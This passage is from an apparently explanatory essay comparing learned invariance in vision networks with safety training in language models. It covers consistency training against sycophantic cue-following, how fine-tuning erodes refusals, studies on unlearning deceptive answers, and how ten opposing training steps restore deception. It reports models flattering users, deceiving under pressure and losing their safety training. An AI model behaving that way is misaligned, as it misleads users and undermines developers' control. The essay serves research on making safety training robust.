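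An invariant model ignores correct cues as well as wrong ones, because f(question, cue) = f(question) for every cue. Whether that is a fault depends on how reliable the cues are. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6, B 0.2, and C and D 0.1 each, and the user suggests B. If users are right 80% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of B by 0.8 and the others by 0.067. After rescaling, B has a probability of 0.75 and the model should change its answer. If users only guess, all four factors are 0.25 and the model should ignore the suggestion.

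Gupta and colleagues trained models with BCT on targets computed this way. The models kept more of their response to correct cues but also more of their response to wrong ones. Using the correct answers to choose the targets did not make the models selective either.

The position of the cue also mattered. During training, every cue came before the question. ACT removed 93% of Llama's tendency to follow wrong suggestions when the cue was in that position, but only 7% when it was at the end of the prompt. Rate matching removed 97% and 62%, respectively. These results resemble those of the experiments in which a network recognised letters only in the parts of the canvas where they had appeared in training.

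More varied training data helped, as it does in vision. When Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma with BCT on cues in four positions, the reduction in cue following for cues at the end of the prompt rose from 18% to 93%. In Llama, BCT had increased cue following there by 21%, but with the varied data it reduced it by 55%. However, the reduction for cues before the question fell from 72% to 38%.

### How fine-tuning erodes safety training

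Qi, Zeng and colleagues first showed that models which had learned to refuse harmful requests became more likely to comply with them after further training on ordinary data with no harmful content (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023).

This is surprising if safety depends on a small part of the model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. A random direction in n dimensions has, on average, d/n of its squared length inside a given d-dimensional subspace. With a billion weights and a thousand sensitive directions, that is one part in a million. Training on mathematics should therefore almost never disturb safety.

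Springer and colleagues argue that the path of training can bend towards the sensitive directions even if it starts at right angles to them. A model with two weights illustrates this. Let s be a weight that matters for safety and u one that doesn't, both starting at 0, and let the fine-tuning loss be

L = −u + 0.1us.

At the start u = 0, so the gradient for s, which is 0.1u, is also 0 and the first step changes only u. As u grows, so does the gradient for s. After a short training time t, u is about t and s is about −0.05t². If the loss of safety is 50s², it is about 0.125t⁴, so doubling the training time makes it about 16 times greater.

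Their theorem gives the same fourth-power growth for large models early in training, under three conditions. A few directions must account for most of the model's sensitivity, the first gradient must nearly avoid them, and the curvature of the new loss must push later steps towards them. The loss of safety is then approximately

½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where Δ is the change in the weights and F is a matrix that measures how strongly each direction affects the model's safe responses. Shen and colleagues' bound on equivariance error also grows with the square of the drift. In the layer for two interchangeable sensors, however, the one-sided data pushed the weights straight out of the equivariant subspace, so the error at first grew with the square of the training time.

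The damage that Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable" is inevitable only where the three conditions hold. They did not measure the third, because the calculation takes too much computation for a large model. In experiments with two small models, they confirmed that a few directions dominate. They also scored each fine-tuned model by how far its weights had moved along those directions. With full fine-tuning, higher scores mostly went with more harmful answers, but with LoRA adapters there was no clear relationship. The scores use the total change in the weights, so they don't show whether curvature caused it.

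Every model fine-tuned in the study became more harmful than the original, including those trained on harmless data. This supports the concern about fine-tuning even if the study's explanation is incomplete.

One possible defence is to find the directions responsible for safety and block any movement along them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested whether such directions exist in five Llama and Qwen models (*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025). They took the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights and kept only the part of a later update that lay along them. Compared with keeping a random part of the same size, this preserved more mathematical ability when the update came from mathematics problems, and more harmfulness when it came from harmful examples.

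When a mathematics dataset contained some harmful examples, removing these directions from the update reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the directions affect learning in general and are not specific to safety.

A few directions can have a large effect on safety while also affecting other abilities, but this overlap makes them harder to protect. An engineer can calculate the equivariant subspace from the equation Wg = gW before seeing any data. There is no such equation for safety, so researchers have to estimate the relevant directions from a trained model.

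### The argument by analogy

The vision results suggest an argument about language models:

1. Learned safety, like learned invariance, is held in place only by training data.
2. Further training without such data therefore lets it drift.
3. Only a constraint on how the weights can vary would prevent this.

If all three premises are true, developers should not expect safety training to survive fine-tuning.

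The first premise is right that learned invariance comes from data, but too strong in claiming that it needs data to persist. In Biscione and Bowers's experiments, invariance to shifts often survived fine-tuning on objects in a single place, even though the fine-tuning data did nothing to maintain it.

The second premise is therefore true only in some cases. Harder datasets caused a greater loss of invariance in the same experiments, so the loss seems to depend on how much the new task changes the weights that produce the invariance.

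Two studies have tested the premise on consistency training itself. The first, *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026), trained two reasoning models with 32 billion weights, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1, to stop affirming falsehoods under pressure. One of its methods, counterfactual distillation, uses the same kind of target as BCT, namely the model's own answer without the pressure. After another 100 steps of training on honest answers to related questions, the rate of apparently deceptive answers rose only from 1.1% to 2.2% in QwQ and from 4.9% to 5.8% in R1.

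This was a mild test, because the honest answers came from the models themselves and so gave the weights little reason to change.

Gupta and colleagues ran a harder test. They fine-tuned their consistency-trained models, and the original models, for 125 steps on general instructions with responses written by other models. They then measured how often a wrong suggestion of the trained kind changed a correct answer:

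| Training before fine-tuning | Gemma: before / after | Llama: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% / 58.9% | 55.5% / 69.9% |
| BCT | 11.6% / 18.5% | 35.0% / 49.2% |
| ACT | 24.1% / 33.0% | 23.6% / 43.4% |
| Attention matching | 25.7% / 36.3% | 27.4% / 42.7% |
| Rate matching | 9.1% / 19.9% | 4.2% / 19.2% |

Every model became more sycophantic, including the two that had never had consistency training. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have increased cue following in general, and most of the benefit of consistency training remained. ACT in Llama may have lost more of its benefit than the general increase explains, but the uncertainty range includes zero extra loss. On kinds of cue not included in the training, some methods lost clearly more than expected from the change in the original model.

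The comparison depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or odds. Rate matching in Llama rose by 15 percentage points, about the same as in the original model, but Llama's odds of following a cue became more than five times as high, while the original model's odds nearly doubled.

Neither study used a new task that required large changes, the condition in which the vision networks lost the most. A stronger test could start with three copies of one model: one with no extra training, one with consistency training, and one trained on the same responses without the cues. The third copy is needed because, in Gemma, training on the model's own responses accounted for two thirds of BCT's effect on the trained cue.

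The researchers would fine-tune all three models on a difficult unrelated task, such as programming in an unfamiliar language, using several step sizes. They would track how far the weights moved and how the models responded to clean and wrapped prompts. In a second set of runs, they would mix wrapped prompts into the new data. The second premise would gain support if the consistency-trained copy lost more than the others, if the loss grew as the weights moved further, and if the added prompts prevented it.

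The third premise is false for vision. Freezing layers, continuing augmentation or penalising drift can preserve much of a learned invariance without making it exact.

A soft constraint also seems to work for refusals. In *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026), the original weights stay frozen, and fine-tuning learns small edits to the model's hidden features. For an edit δ, the training loss includes the penalty

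‖Pδ‖²,

where P picks out the part of the edit that lies along directions associated with refusal. The fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models refused harmful requests about as reliably as the originals and remained competitive on the new tasks. Freezing the weights was not enough by itself, since edits learned from harmful data without the penalty quickly weakened refusal.

This result is in some tension with that of Ponkshe and colleagues, who found no separate safety directions in weights or activations. But a penalty can be useful even if the directions it protects also serve other purposes, as long as the new task can mostly use different ones.

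### Rewordings do not form a group

Every quarter-turn has an inverse, and a program can compute its exact effect on any image. Harmless rewordings of a request have neither property. A series of small changes that each seem harmless can add up to a different request, just as small distortions of an image can add up to a large one.

Without a group, the methods for adding exact symmetry to a pretrained model do not apply. A program cannot average a model's answers over all rewordings of a prompt, because nobody can list them. Canonicalisation would require a program that strips misleading text from any prompt and leaves the plain request. Irpan and colleagues consider this "unwrapping" impractical for arbitrary harmful prompts. The word swaps that Basu and colleagues used for fairness do form a group, since swapping twice restores the sentence, but they cover only listed words.

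Consistency training needs only pairs of prompts that should get the same response, so it does not require a group. Augmentation with rotations of up to 15° does not use a complete group either, and it can still make a network less sensitive to small rotations. Without one, developers lose the proof that the behaviour extends to every input.

### Safe behaviour depends on context

The text around a request often matters, unlike the orientation of a tissue slide. A model should not change a factual answer because a user insists, but it should keep a secret when asked to and follow the instructions of the company that deploys it.

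Tang and Khanna found that training a model to ignore pressure can also make it ignore these legitimate instructions, which they call "context blindness". With counterfactual distillation, the models almost stopped deceiving users but kept only 2 of 30 secrets. Their remedy is to start the target reasoning with a short acknowledgment of the pressure and a decision not to give in to it. They also train the model on examples of legitimate instructions. They call the combination PACT:

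| Model | Training | Deceptive answers | Secrets kept, of 30 | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | None | 66.6% | 27 | 94.2% |
| QwQ | Counterfactual distillation | 0.7% | 2 | 74.8% |
| QwQ | PACT | 1.0% | 28 | 93.6% |
| R1 | None | 50.4% | 28 | 82.4% |
| R1 | Counterfactual distillation | 2.5% | 2 | 54.8% |
| R1 | PACT | 2.5% | 25 | 81.4% |

On questions that QwQ could not answer alone, PACT reduced the model's agreement with correct users from 82% to 30%, and with incorrect users from 58% to 4%. PACT does not teach a model to recognise a correct suggestion, and on those questions the model has no way to tell the two kinds of user apart. Still, the results for secrets and instructions show that developers can remove one effect of the context while keeping others, if their data include both.

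### A consistent model can be consistently unsafe

Invariance does not determine the level of error, as the untrained equivariant networks showed. A language model satisfies f(w(p)) = f(p) if it complies with every harmful request, wrapped or not, and also if it refuses everything.

Irpan and colleagues avoided the first outcome by training only on prompts where the model refused the clean version and complied with the wrapped one. This works if developers can identify good behaviour on clean prompts and the model already shows it. Consistency training cannot supply the good behaviour. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

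### Some fine-tuning opposes safety deliberately

A hospital that fine-tunes on upright slides is only neglecting rotation, but someone who fine-tunes a language model may want to remove its safety training. Tang and Khanna found that, after counterfactual distillation, ten training steps towards deceptive answers raised the rate of apparent deception from 1.1% to 65.2% in QwQ and from 4.9% to 82.5% in R1. PACT was hardly more resistant, with final rates of 59.3% in QwQ and 78.6% in R1.

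The old behaviour seems to remain in the model and be easy to restore. The same ten steps taught the original models to give in on only 44% and 31% of the questions where they had not done so before. Gupta and colleagues found that, in their smaller models, the attention heads that carried a cue's influence before consistency training still carried most of its remaining influence afterwards.

Developers can prepare a model for this kind of training by simulating it. In Tang and Khanna's tests, this preparation kept the rate after ten opposing steps to 4.0% in QwQ and 10.7% in R1, but it failed to protect QwQ after 25 steps. It also made the context blindness worse.

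A built-in safety constraint would resist opposing data while it stayed in place, just as a rotation-invariant network cannot learn to tell a printed 6 from a 9. But anyone who has the weights can change the code that runs them, for example by exporting a G-CNN to ordinary layers and training those. Even a perfect constraint would therefore protect a model only while its developer controlled the fine-tuning.

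### What designers can build into a language model

Designers can build some exact symmetries into language models. One is indifference to the order of a set of items, such as the options in a multiple-choice question or the documents a model must compare. An ordinary model often gives a different answer when the order changes, because it labels each token with its position and each token can draw only on the tokens before it.

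Designers can remove both causes. They start the position count afresh for each option and prevent the options from drawing on one another. Text after the options can still draw on all of them, and its position count starts after the longest option. A later token then combines the options' tokens by attention,

Σ exp(q·kᵢ)vᵢ / Σ exp(q·kᵢ),

where q depends on the later token, and kᵢ and vᵢ depend on token i of the options. Since kᵢ and vᵢ no longer depend on the order of the options, reordering them only rearranges the terms of the two sums. As with group convolution, the proof holds for any weights, so the symmetry survives fine-tuning even on data where the correct option always comes first.

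McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to existing models in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, which lowered accuracy slightly on average. *Set-LLM* (2025) uses a similar design and trains the modified model. The guarantee covers the text of the options but not labels such as A and B, which must move with the text or be removed.

This can help with safety evaluations in which one language model judges two answers, because the verdict would no longer depend on which answer comes first. It does not stop a model from giving dangerous instructions, whatever order the documents are in. It also would not fix the weakness that Gupta and colleagues found, because moving a cue from before the options to after them does not reorder the options.

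Order also matters in most text. In a conversation, a user may correct an earlier statement or withdraw permission, and the model's response has to depend on which message came last. Designers can therefore apply the constraint only to the parts of a prompt whose order they know is irrelevant.
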